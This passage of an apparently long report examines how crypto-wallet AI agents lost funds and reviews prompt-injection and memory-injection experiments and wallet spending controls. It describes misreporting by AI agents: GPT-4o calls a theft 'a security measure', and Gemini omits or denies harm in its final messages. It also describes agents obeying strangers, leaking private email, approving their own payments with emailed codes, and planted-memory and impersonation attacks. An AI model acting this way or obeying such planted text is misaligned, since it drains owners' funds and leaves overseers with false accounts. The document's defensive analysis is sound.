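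A thief who had broken into the central store of keys would probably have taken money from more than 14 wallets, unless Bankr stopped the theft early or the thief picked only the fullest ones. The thief could also have stolen individual logins, API keys or exported private keys, perhaps through a malicious website or program, which would explain the small number of victims. The advice to victims to watch their devices is consistent with this.

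Public evidence could rule out some of these possibilities. If Grok relayed the orders on X, its account should show a post shortly before each transfer. If money kept leaving the wallets after Bankr halted transactions, someone was probably signing with keys outside Bankr's control. Bankr doesn't seem to have published a post-mortem that settles the matter, so the cause should count as unknown.

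AMBCrypto's background paragraph merges two separate events. It says that earlier in 2026 someone deceived Grok into having Bankr launch a token and then took the money. But Grok's token launches were in March 2025, and the theft came fourteen months later. A reader who learns about the breach from this article will think there was one continuous series of tricks on Grok, which makes Yu's theory seem more likely than the evidence supports.

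### Telling persuasion, error and intrusion apart

Each kind of evidence about such a loss answers different questions.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain record | Which address paid, how much, when, and that the signature was valid | Who asked for the signature, and why |
| Public posts | What strangers and the agent's account wrote before the payment | Who controlled the account, and what happened in private or in deleted posts |
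| Private logs | What the model read, which tool calls it made, and who logged in | Whether someone has changed or left out records |
| Operator's statement | What the operator is willing to say publicly, sometimes with details only an insider would know | Whether it is true and complete |

The blockchain record is the hardest to forge, but it reveals the least about the cause, because a tricked agent, a confused agent and a thief with a stolen key can all produce the same valid transaction. It is most useful for checking claims about amounts and timing, such as Pash's $300 purchase.

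Private logs are the best evidence of the cause. An unfamiliar login, or a payment that doesn't match any tool call or post by the model, would suggest an intrusion. If the model chose the payment, its context at that moment contains whatever persuaded or confused it. But that context usually includes a stranger's message, stale data and the owner's vague instructions, so the text alone may not show which was responsible.

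An experiment can separate these influences. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, treat an incident report as a claim about cause and effect. They rebuild the situation offline with the suspected cause, H, and again with only that cause removed. For a given model, the effect of H on the chance of the harm, h, is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the condition instead of merely observing it. If the harm is just as common without H, then H didn't cause it.

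For Lobstar Wilde, an experimenter could separately vary whether the message is a plea for money or an ordinary greeting, and whether the agent's notes mention the gifted tokens. If Pash is right, the plea should mostly determine whether the agent gives anything, and the notes should determine whether it gives everything. A test that varied only the plea would make the stranger look responsible for the whole loss, because the agent would usually give nothing without a plea.

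Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Lobstar Wilde transfer and the one that Grok relayed. None of the five current models in their main tests repeated either mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, repeated both. They conclude that current models no longer make these mistakes. However, they ran most replications only three times per model, and by their own calculation, no failures in 15 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 20%. They also seem to have treated the Lobstar Wilde case as a token amount in the wrong unit, which isn't the error Pash describes. Current models might notice a wrong unit and still mistake an old gift for a new purchase.

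Agents' descriptions of their own actions are much weaker evidence. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions of these experiments, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them. If AIXBT's maintainer is right, AIXBT made the opposite mistake by saying it had been fooled when nobody had fooled it.

Logs are also imperfect evidence, because the person whose conduct is in question often holds them and could alter them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. Its software records each tool call and result, then signs a hash, a short fingerprint of all the records so far. It sends the signed hash to the user and regularly stores one on a blockchain. If the operator later changes a record, the hash of the altered records won't match the signed one.

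With such a system, Pash could have shown that he hadn't edited the logs after the transfer. It would help less in the other two cases, because Hua and colleagues assume that the software records events correctly, and they exclude attacks that tamper with the recording or pass through other agents that lack it. An intruder with enough access to AIXBT's servers might have tampered with the recording, and an order relayed by Grok would have passed through an agent that lacked it. A log of payments can also prove that an agent broke a spending rule without showing why.

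### What incident databases can and can't add

Databases make scattered cases easier to find, but most collect reports without investigating the events. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76. Two others conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Most corrections concerned a number, a date or a model's name.

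The AIXBT entry in the AI Incident Database has several of these problems. A copy from April 2025 states the theft and its method as facts, while the current version adds "allegedly" and "reported". The new wording reflects the uncertainty better, but the entry still relies on one article. It lists 0xhungusman as the agent's deployer, although The Block and Protos connect only the maintainer with the project. An automatic classifier filed the case under security vulnerabilities and attacks and gave the cause as an intentional human act, which would be correct whether the person tricked the agent with a post or broke into a dashboard.

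The OECD and the AI Incident Database both mention malicious or fraudulent prompts in the AIXBT case, but neither claims to have seen the agent's logs, so their agreement adds little support to the theory that someone persuaded the agent.

Statistics from these collections need similar care. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm had no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. These counts are weak evidence of how often strangers cause a public agent's losses. The most common harm in the 72 cases was lost data, often because a coding agent deleted the wrong thing, and most coding agents don't take messages from the public. The catalogue also excludes incidents in which the agent's own choice didn't cause the harm, so it would omit a theft carried out entirely through a stolen dashboard login.

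The catalogue has ten eligible incidents involving agents that pay and trade, including demonstrations by researchers. Four involve instructions from an untrusted source, and one involves manipulation in conversation. The other five involve payments to the wrong place or in the wrong amount, or powers that nobody had limited. Ten cases, some with disputed causes, are too few to estimate how often persuasion is to blame when such an agent loses money.

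## Controlled tests of agents that read messages from strangers

Outsiders could only guess what text AIXBT's model had received before funds left its wallet. Researchers who set up an agent themselves can see its whole context, send it a hostile message and check which tool it calls. But they choose the software, the wallet and the attack, so their results apply to other agents only as far as those choices are realistic.

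### A plain request for money

Patlan and colleagues connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and told it to post and engage with replies. At first the wallet held test currency on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum whose tokens are worthless. One reply asked the agent to transfer 0.001 ETH to an address described as "my other account", and the agent sent it. When the team repeated the request on the main Ethereum network, the agent sent real ether, worth about $2.

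In this message, a stranger simply asked for money and got it. The message used none of the tricks that won the Freysa contest, though the words "my other account" might suggest that the writer already had some claim on the agent.

This experiment is more realistic than most on such agents, because the framework, the platform and (the second time) the money were all real. It shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work, because the team reports one transfer on each network and doesn't say how many times it tried. An agent might also treat a request for $2 differently from a request for $50,000.

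The team then tried a common defence, labelling text from strangers as untrusted. The software put each post between a pair of tags, and the system prompt told the model to treat anything between them as data, not instructions. With this change, the agent refused the request.

The labels may not have made the difference, because the new prompt also included warnings about harmful instructions from other users and about transfers of funds. The warning about transfers might have been enough alone. The prompt was also inconsistent, because it twice instructed the model to include an available action if a post requested one, although posts were supposed to be treated only as data. Testing the labels properly would require running the same attack with the labels alone, with the warnings alone and with both.

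### False memories

None of the prompt-based defences that Patlan and colleagues tried on X, including the new prompt, could block a stranger's request for a transfer if the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. ElizaOS stores its conversations with all users on all platforms in one database and feeds parts of them back into the model's context. The owner's payment was therefore in the history, and a stranger's request looked like another request of the same kind.

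An attacker can also write the history. In the team's formula for the context, (p, d, k, h), the history is h. What the agent reads and does at one step can become part of its history at the next. If an attacker manipulates the context at step t−1, the context at step t is

c*ₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ₋₁ ⊕ c*ₜ₋₁),

where ⊕ means that the second item is added to the first and the asterisk marks a manipulated context. The new prompt pₜ and the new data dₜ can both be completely innocent. This is memory injection, and the team demonstrated it across two platforms.

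1. An attacker wrote to the agent on Discord. Most of the message imitated the format in which ElizaOS stores past conversations, and it included false instructions about where to send money. It ended with a harmless question about flowers.
2. The agent answered the question about flowers and did nothing else, so anyone watching would have seen an ordinary exchange. The software saved the whole message.
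3. Later, a user on X asked the agent to send ether to someone. The software loaded the saved text into the context, and the agent sent the ether to the attacker's address.

Labelling posts on X didn't help because the false instructions came from the agent's own history, which the model had good reason to rely on. The user's request was also genuine, so the model had no suspicious demand to refuse. The only thing wrong was the address, which the model could copy from what looked like an earlier transaction because the planted text contained the exact output the model was supposed to give the wallet plugin.

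This agent was supposed to make transfers for people who asked on X. Stricter labels that made it treat every post there as data would have led it to refuse the user's genuine request as well.

The Discord attack moved only test currency and was again a demonstration without a success rate. But shared memory was part of how ElizaOS worked, so an owner could have been exposed without making any unusual choices. A stranger needed only permission to send a message, not access to the database.

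Patlan and colleagues also tested a version that does require access. They wrote an instruction directly into the database of an agent that helps people with transfers on Cosmos, another blockchain network. The agent then sent a user's test tokens to the wrong address. An attacker would have to break into the system first to do this, so this case is more like the intrusion that AIXBT's maintainer described than a hostile reply.

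### CrAIBench

The team built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks, to measure how often such attacks work. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking the price of ether and then placing an order that fits the recent trend. The team combined these tasks with attacks to make 564 test cases. Another 31 single-step tasks have 121 test cases.

The tasks fall into three groups. The first covers basic operations such as transfers, with blunt attacks. The second covers trading, with more persuasive attacks. The third covers digital collectibles and votes in online organisations, with the most manipulative attacks. In every group, the attacker tries to make the agent change a detail of the user's request or do something else entirely.

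The team tested four models that were current in early 2025: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 from Anthropic. In the prompt injection tests, the hostile text was in data the agent fetched. It addressed the model by name and was written as if it came from the user. In the memory injection tests, the hostile text was in a summary of past actions, introduced by a neutral phrase.

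Each model ran with three system prompts. "Default" contained no special warnings. "Secure" told the model to watch for risky instructions in its memory and in the data it fetched. "Confirmation" required the user's explicit approval before any transaction. All three also labeled the fetched data or memory as content the model should not obey.

The table combines the three groups of multi-step tasks, counting every test case equally.

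| Model | System prompt | Tasks completed without an attack | Prompt injections that succeeded | Memory injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Default | 90% | 59% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Secure | 84% | 58% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Confirmation | 13% | 18% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Default | 90% | 74% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | Secure | 90% | 29% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Confirmation | 19% | 5% | 48% |
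| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Default | 76% | 75% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Secure | 79% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Confirmation | 35% | 13% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Default | 93% | 2% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Secure | 93% | 1% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Confirmation | 75% | 1% | 40% |

Labels alone did not reliably protect most of these models. With the default prompt and the hostile text labelled, about three quarters of the prompt injections succeeded against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared with 2% against Claude Sonnet 3.7. The choice of model therefore made a large difference, but we can't tell how much the labels contributed because no test left them out.

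With the confirmation prompt, GPT-4o completed only 19% of its assigned tasks, presumably because it kept stopping to ask for approval. The prompt may seem to work well against attacks partly because the agent does so little. Even so, GPT-4o carried out 48% of the memory attacks, perhaps in part because some planted memories included a claim that the user had already approved the action. In the group with the most manipulative attacks, memory injections succeeded against GPT-4o-mini slightly more often with the confirmation prompt (89%) than with the default one (85%).

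In one of the team's transcripts of a successful theft, a user asked GPT-4o to buy ether. A false memory had been planted that the user's security policy required the agent to sell 5 ETH through a particular account first. GPT-4o sold the 5 ETH, bought the ether the user wanted, and told the user it had made the sale "as a security measure".

### What CrAIBench leaves out

The memory figures come from tests that start with the false memory already in place. A real attacker must first get the agent to store the text and later to retrieve it at the right moment. If half the attempts fail at these steps, a 75% success rate falls to 37.5%. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) introduces a benchmark that covers the whole sequence for personal agents. It checks whether the agent stores the planted text, whether its reply reveals the attack, and whether the text changes the agent's behaviour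 in a later session.

Some of memory injection's extra success may also come from the type of message that carried it. Developers mark every message in a model's context with a role, such as "user" for the person it serves or "tool" for fetched data. In the published transcript, the planted memory was labelled as data but came in a message with the "user" role, as the user's real request did. Prompt injections came in the results of tool calls, where a well-trained model expects untrusted text.

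The number of test cases also makes the results look more certain than they are. The trading group has 390 cases because each of its 78 tasks is tested with five attacks, and the team designed its attacks to work across many tasks. One unusually persuasive attack can therefore raise the success rate in dozens of cases at once. Trading also makes up 69% of the multi-step cases, so the combined figures mostly describe that group.

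The most successful defence was to train the model. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added memory attacks and 3,000 ordinary requests. Before training, 103 of the 121 single-step memory attacks succeeded. Afterwards, two did, and the model still completed 87% of its ordinary tasks. However, the training attacks were of the same general kind as the test attacks, and nobody tried to write new attacks against the trained model. The test also left out the multi-step tasks, which are closer to what a trading agent does.

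### Labels and newer models

Wang and colleagues tested labels on newer models in their offline reconstructions of incidents. They counted labels together with similar defences, such as a rule in the system prompt or a second model that monitors actions. With these defences, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 39 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in two of 39 and GPT-5.6-sol in three of 42. Harm was much more common with Gemini 3.5 Flash (11 of 39) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (10 of 39).

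The team rewrote an attack to get around the defence, and the new version succeeded in all three sessions with each of the two weaker models and in none with the other three models. Three sessions per model are far too few to give a precise rate, but the pattern is similar to CrAIBench's. Labels seem to help most with models that are already good at resisting hostile text, and they offer limited protection against an attacker who can adapt. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated 12 recent defences.

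In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) set up an agent on OpenClaw, the framework behind Lobstar Wilde. The agent had working email and chat accounts and a Solana wallet that held a small amount of real money. They tested it with five models from early 2026: GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker had five goals, including transferring 0.0001 SOL, worth less than a cent, and stealing private email.

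In one part of the experiment, the attacker joined a group chat with the agent on WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, mentioned the agent and told it what to do. The attacker wasn't the owner and had never been authorised to message the agent privately. Each of the five models faced 15 such attacks, covering five goals on each of the three platforms. Every attack succeeded, including every transfer.

Zhao and colleagues found the likely reason in OpenClaw's code. It gave messages from anyone in the group the same "user" role as the owner's messages, so the model had no reliable way to tell them apart. OpenClaw restricted some tools to the owner, but the agent could also reach the wallet through its general ability to run commands.

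Attacks by email, which OpenClaw passed to the model as the results of a tool call, succeeded much less often. The five models together carried out 23 of 250 attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out one of its 50, and GPT-5.3-Codex carried out ten. The comparison is imperfect because the emails used ten disguises, such as a fake chain of approvals, while the group messages stated the request directly. Still, one would expect a direct request to fail more often than a disguised one if the model knew that both came from strangers.

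This is probably the most useful result for owners of agents on X, because a reply there could reach the model in either form. If the owner's software passes replies to the model as user messages, even a strong model may treat every stranger as its owner. A buyer who compares models by their resistance to prompt injection could miss this problem, because the mistake is in the code around the model.

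The experiment is highly realistic, but the group chat result comes from one version of OpenClaw with its default settings. The email rates are rough because each attack ran only once per model. The team also chose the email disguises from a larger collection after pilot runs. A model judged whether attacks had succeeded, with help from transaction records and other direct evidence. The tiny payment is another weakness, because a model might reasonably let a fraction of a cent go unquestioned.

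### Newer agents with wallets

Two other experiments from 2026 gave hostile text to agents that could make payments. *I-HITL* (2026) tested agents with access to their user's email and a wallet from Circle, the company behind the USDC stablecoin. Users approve certain payments from this wallet with a one-time code sent by email, so an agent that can read the inbox can approve its own payments.

Hostile emails often got Qwen and DeepSeek models to do this and send money to the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Flash did it in one run, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT and Claude models mostly resisted. The setup is realistic because many people want an assistant that handles both email and payments. Circle has since warned users not to give an agent access to the inbox that receives the codes.

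*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model on ten wallet tasks, running each task once per model. Six of the tasks contained an injection. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake trading pool and did not pay a bogus fee. Opus also refused a fraudulent token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership. Haiku, by its own report, tried to go along with both, but a safety filter stopped it.

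Both models proposed to deposit money in a fraudulent bridge described in the documentation the agent consulted. A bridge is a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The agent needed one for its task, so the false entry only had to supply information, not give orders. A model that is very good at ignoring strangers' commands can still believe false information they provide. The winning entry in the Freysa contest similarly relied on a false description of a tool.

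Six injections per model are enough to find a weakness but not to estimate how common it is. The models also knew they were on a test network, which could have made them more careful than in normal use, or less careful because no real money was at risk.

### Live agents and people who weren't their owners

All of these experiments use attacks that the researchers prepared in advance. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead let 20 AI researchers interact freely with six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026 and encouraged them to break the agents. Two of the agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, access to a Discord server, and their own virtual computers on which they could run any command. They controlled files and messages, but not money.

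The agents did most of what people other than their owner asked. Two of them listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them and often gave no reason. Another researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. A fourth agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole email.

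Some of this may not count as disobedience. An assistant on a shared server might reasonably assume its owner wants it to help colleagues with small tasks, and the owner of a public-facing agent may want it to help strangers too. But no sensible owner would want an agent to give away other people's private email.

The same study found that obvious attacks failed. One researcher tried more than 14 variations of encoded instructions, commands hidden in an image and fake administrator tags, and the agent rejected them all. Models have learned to recognise these kinds of tricks. An ordinary request from the wrong person has none of these signs of an attack, so to refuse it the agent has to identify who is asking and determine what that person is allowed to have.

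The agents often got this wrong, but in one test Ash recognized a false owner. A researcher whom Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to the owner's and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, wasn't the owner's, and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from there, and it accepted the name without checking the ID. It followed the researcher's orders to prepare to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and instructions, and change its own name and the person in charge of it.

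Ash could tell the two accounts apart, but it did so only when something in the conversation prompted it to check. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions, so that every new conversation starts with it. That would help, but the model would still have to compare the IDs itself. In Privy's guide to building a payment bot, ordinary code looks up the wallet by the author's ID every time.

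Another attack relied on guilt. Ash had named several researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them rejected each apology and demanded more. Ash deleted the names from its memory, showed some of its internal records and finally agreed to leave the server. It stayed when its real owner stepped in and told it to. Ash still gave the owner's instructions more weight than anyone else's, but that only helps when the owner is available to intervene.

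One agent sometimes corrected another. When a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later discussed the request, and Doug warned Mira that it looked like an attempt to explore their systems. Mira said it would stop complying. Two agents can also make the same mistake. Both rightly dismissed an email claiming that someone had taken over their owner's accounts, but they checked the claim by messaging the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the email had been true.

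The study doesn't show how often any of these attacks would succeed, because Shapira and colleagues set out to find examples of failure and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one thought of opening a new channel. The conditions also differed from those on X. The participants were experts with permission to attack, the agents had few restrictions, and the software was new and often broke down. But over two weeks of contact with many people, the agents had time to accumulate memories and relationships, which a short test with prepared messages can't reproduce.

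That made it possible to observe a memory injection develop in a live agent. A researcher suggested to Ash that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit it and later added invented holidays with special rules and a list of banned members. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

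In the ElizaOS attack, the harmful text was in the database, where a careful owner could have found it. Ash's memory held only a link to a document that had been harmless when Ash saved the link. To catch a later change, the owner would have had to recheck the document every time Ash read it.

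## Limits enforced outside the model

Even if a stranger persuades a model to make a payment, the surrounding software must still sign it. An owner can therefore place ordinary code between the model's tool call and the wallet's key to check each payment against fixed rules. This code doesn't process the stranger's arguments, so it treats a payment the same way whether the model relied on a false tool description, copied an address from a planted memory or made its own mistake.

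MLH's *Put a deny-by-default policy between your agent and its wallet*, a lesson for programmers, shows how to build such a check for an agent with a Solana wallet. The model can request any transfer, but a separate function tests the request before anything signs it:

1. The recipient must be a valid Solana address.
2. The address must be on a recipient allowlist, a list of the only addresses the agent may pay.
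3. The amount must be a positive whole number of lamports, the smallest unit of SOL.
4. The amount must be within a spending cap of 0.1 SOL per transfer.
5. The transfer must not bring the session's total above 0.25 SOL.

If a request fails any of these tests, the code never calls the signing function. It sends the reason back to the model, which can explain the refusal to the user. Learners then test the rules by claiming to be the owner in an emergency and asking for 1 SOL. The model may accept the claim, but the code blocks the transfer because it is ten times the cap. Learners also ask for three transfers of 0.1 SOL in a row. The first two go through, but the third fails because it would bring the total to 0.3 SOL, which is over the limit. Without a limit on the total, a stranger could empty the wallet 0.1 SOL at a time.

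A public-facing agent would need a more robust version of the lesson's code, which resets the running total to zero whenever the program restarts. The code also adds a transfer to the total only after the network confirms it, so two simultaneous requests could both pass even if together they exceed the limit. The rules and the key are on the same computer as the agent, so an agent that can run any command there, as many OpenClaw agents can, might edit the rules or use the key directly.

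### Who can change the limits

Wallet companies can avoid the last problem by enforcing limits on their own servers. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* recommends a cap on each payment, for example 1 USDC, and an hourly or daily ceiling. Fireblocks enforces both. The company warns that checking the balance does not replace these limits, since a funded wallet pays whatever the seller charges unless a rule prevents it.

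The agent must also be unable to change the limits itself. According to Binance's *security settings*, users of its agent wallet can ask the agent for their daily limit but can change it only in the Binance app. Coinbase, another exchange, also lets only the owner control spending limits. A stranger who persuades such an agent to raise its limit gains nothing, because the agent has no tool for doing so.

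Circle confirms a change to a limit with a one-time code sent by email. This is weaker protection if the agent can read the inbox. In the *I-HITL* experiments, some agents used emailed codes to approve their own payments, and an agent could presumably approve a higher limit the same way.

### How the controls work

Spending caps limit the size of a loss. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default caps of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. The software rejects a larger payment outright instead of sending part of it. Circle's *custom policies* gives a default cap of 100 USDC per month. Owners who set their own limits must set a per-transaction limit, a daily limit, a weekly limit and a monthly limit.

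A dollar cap works only if the software can determine what a payment is worth. Circle's transfer limits count only USDC and EURC, its dollar and euro stablecoins. But Freysa and AIXBT lost ether, Grok's wallet lost DRB and Lobstar Wilde gave away LOBSTAR, so a cap that counts only stablecoins would not have covered any of these four payments. The price of a new token with little trading may also be unreliable or missing, and the software must then either reject the payment or let it through uncounted.

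Recipient allowlists limit where money can go, whatever the token is worth. Bankr's version is off by default and includes a cooldown period, presumably so that an intruder who adds an address can't pay it immediately. Allowlists have a gap on Ethereum and similar networks, where a wallet can sign an approval that lets another address take its tokens later, up to a set amount. Circle counts the full amount when the wallet signs, and for USDC or EURC its recipient rules can check who will get the approval. But once the approval is on the blockchain, the other party can use it without going through Circle again. Bankr offers a switch, also off by default, that blocks arbitrary contract calls, in which the agent sends its own instructions to a program on the blockchain.

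According to Bankr's *Safety & Access Control*, a read-only API key removes an agent's tools for transfers, trades and token launches but keeps those for balances, prices and research. That guide lists read-only mode as off by default, but *Bankr*, a copy of the company's instructions on the Agent Skills site, describes new keys as read-only unless the owner asks for more access. The two may describe different versions of the software, so owners should check the setting.

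With owner confirmation, the software asks a person before it signs a transaction. Fireblocks can be set to ask only when a payment exceeds a threshold, so small payments don't interrupt anyone. CryptoSlate recommends letting the assistant draft a transaction and having a separate wallet program approve it. The approval screen should take the recipient and amount from the transaction itself, because a deceived model's summary may repeat the attacker's false explanation. In one CrAIBench test, GPT-4o told the user that a theft was a security measure.

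A delay is a weaker form of confirmation. The software holds the payment for, say, 15 minutes and then sends it unless the owner cancels. This protects the owner only if they are watching during the delay.

A small separate wallet limits the loss to its balance, and the software doesn't need price data to enforce that limit. Bankr advises owners to give a working agent its own account, wallet and key, which keeps their personal money out of reach. The wallet's balance can grow, however. Grok's and Lobstar Wilde's wallets received trading fees and gifts, so keeping the balances small would have required someone to move the surplus out regularly.

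Owners can also stop a wallet from taking orders through public posts, for example with the switch that Bankr offers. Another option is to charge a fee per message, which a stranger must pay before the model reads anything. The fee reduces the number of attempts, but Freysa's players showed that people will pay hundreds of dollars when the prize is large enough.

### Applying a $500 cap to the known losses

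The table applies Bankr's default limits to four losses. It assumes that the software values the tokens at the published prices and that nobody can raise the cap. The last column gives the number of days a thief would need to take the same sum at $500 a day.

| Case | Reported loss | Loss from the same request under the cap | Days at $500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | $47,316 | $0 | 95 |
| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | $174,570 | $0 | 350 |
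| Lobstar Wilde | $441,000 on paper | $0 | 882 |
| AIXBT | Just over $100,000 | At most $500 | Just over 200 |

The cap would have helped so much because the payments were so large. Bankr publishes the default cap, so a thief could look it up and ask for less. If the agent kept obeying, an owner who checked the wallet once a week could lose about $3,500 before noticing.

The cap also fits Lobstar Wilde's mistake unusually well, because it would have allowed the gift of about $300 that the agent meant to send and rejected the 52 million tokens it actually sent. But if purchases also counted towards the limit, buying $300 of tokens and giving them away would have totalled $600, and the software would have rejected even the intended gift.

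Limits on individual wallets add up across a platform. In May 2026, 14 Bankr wallets lost $150,000. A daily cap of $500 per wallet would have limited their combined losses to $7,000 a day if the thief sent the orders through Bankr. A thief with the private keys could have bypassed Bankr and its caps.

The transfer from Grok's wallet was roughly 350 times Bankr's present default limit, but it is unclear whether Bankr had these limits at the time. The company may have introduced them afterwards, or the software may not have counted DRB towards them. Alternatively, the membership NFT may have lifted the limit, as Rivera Campos's description of the incident suggests.

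### Which controls would have helped

The next table compares the controls across the same four cases. "Guess" marks an answer that depends on a disputed cause or on what a person would have done.

| Control | Freysa | Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | Lobstar Wilde | AIXBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 spending cap | Stops the payment | Stops it if the software can price DRB | Stops it if the software can price LOBSTAR | Guess: shrinks or stops it if the intruder can't raise the cap |
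| Recipient allowlist | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, along with every other gift to a stranger | Guess: stops it if the intruder can't edit the list |
| Read-only mode | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Guess: stops it if the intruder can't switch the mode off |
| Owner confirmation | Stops it if the developers refuse | Stops it, because nobody would approve | Guess: Pash might have approved another gift without checking the amount | Guess: stops it if the request reaches a person outside the dashboard |
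| 15-minute delay | Guess: depends on whether the developers are watching | Guess: probably no help, since nobody at xAI managed the wallet | Guess: depends on whether Pash is watching | Guess: depends on whether the team is watching |
| Small separate wallet | No help, since the prize was already in its own pool | No help unless someone removes the fees | No help unless Pash removes the gifted tokens | Shrinks the loss to the balance |
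| Ignoring orders in public posts | Doesn't apply | Stops it | No help, since the agent called its own tools | Guess: probably stops it |
| Fee per message | Already in place, and failed | Guess: a thief would probably have paid | Guess: might have deterred a joke | No help if the intruder used the dashboard |

Freysa's developers couldn't have used any control that stopped the payment, because it would also have stopped the winner from collecting the prize and so ended the contest. xAI, by contrast, had never wanted Grok to make payments, so the company could have refused orders in posts without losing anything.

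If AIXBT's maintainer was right that an intruder got into the agent's dashboard, a spending cap would have helped only if the intruder couldn't change it from there. Keeping little money in the wallet is the safest recommendation for this case, because it limits the loss whether someone fooled the model or broke in. AIXBT's tipping wallet held more than $100,000, far more than an agent needs for tips.

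### What the controls cost

An allowlist doesn't suit an agent meant to tip strangers, because the owner can't list them in advance. The owner can instead cap tips, for example at $5 each and $50 per day. Strangers could still claim the whole $50 with invented stories, and genuine recipients would then get nothing until the next day. A limit of one tip per address wouldn't prevent this, because anyone can create more addresses for free.

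Coinbase sells two kinds of agent wallet. One lets the agent pay only for services that use x402, a standard for software that buys things online, and doesn't let it send money to an address of its choice. The other lets the agent send money and tip creators. Even the stricter wallet doesn't limit payments to approved recipients, as an allowlist would, so a thief might offer a worthless service through x402. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes spending caps per session and per transaction. If every conversation counts as a new session, the session cap gives a public-facing agent little protection, because strangers can start as many conversations as they like.

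Confirmation requires the owner to be available, which the agent was often supposed to make unnecessary. An owner who has to approve dozens of harmless tips may stop reading them. A threshold lets the agent handle small payments alone and wait for the owner only when a mistake would be expensive. An agent like tee_hee_he, whose makers locked themselves out, can't rely on an owner's approval. Its makers could build a cap into the program before sealing it, but nobody could then adjust the cap or pause the wallet in an emergency.

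Some powers are hard to limit with numerical caps. Code can allow an agent one token launch per week, but a single launch may attract millions of dollars, as DRB did. Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT cost its wallet nothing, so no spending cap would have affected it. Bankr's tools allow token launches by default, according to Agent Skills, but the owner can turn launches off when creating a key.

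Posting is even harder to control. Wallet addresses have a fixed format, so software can easily recognise one in a draft and hold the draft for the owner to review. But it can't recognise every endorsement by its format. Catching the others requires judging what the post means, and if the owner gives that job to another model, a stranger may be able to fool it too.

### Insurance for broken promises

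In October 2026, Hua and colleagues proposed compensating people after an agent does something wrong. Under their scheme, verifiable agent insurance, the company providing an agent registers a promise on a blockchain and deposits money to back it. For example, the company might promise that the agent will pay only approved merchants and never more than a set amount at once.

The promise is a rule φ(T; θ), where T is the signed record of the agent's actions and θ holds the settings. If the settings are a list L and a cap m, the agent breaks the promise when it makes any payment i for which

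rᵢ ∉ L or aᵢ > m,

where rᵢ is the recipient and aᵢ the amount. The rule contains nothing about why the agent paid, so a plea, a fake system message and a translation in Morse code all lead to the same verdict.

A user who thinks the agent has broken a promise files a claim and puts down a bond. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, who checks that nobody has altered it and applies the rule. If the agent broke the promise, or the provider fails to produce a matching record, the contract pays the user a fixed sum and returns the bond. Otherwise the provider receives the bond. The scheme doesn't block the original payment, and the fixed sum may be much smaller than the loss.

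The team tested the rules on records from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, the rules detected 399 of 427 successful attacks. But the team knew the attackers' goals when it wrote the promises. For example, one promise banned messages containing the exact phishing link the attacker used. A provider who doesn't know what attackers will try would probably detect fewer attacks.

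Results were worse for simulated customer service agents, whose rules included getting a customer's consent before making changes. The detection software found violations in 49 of the 274 runs that contained any, or 18%. After the team changed the agents' software to record consent as structured data, the figure rose to 60%. Across all the benchmarks, the detection software also reported violations in about 7% of the runs that had none. In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the request. The address wasn't on the structured list of recipients, so the rule treated the email as a violation.

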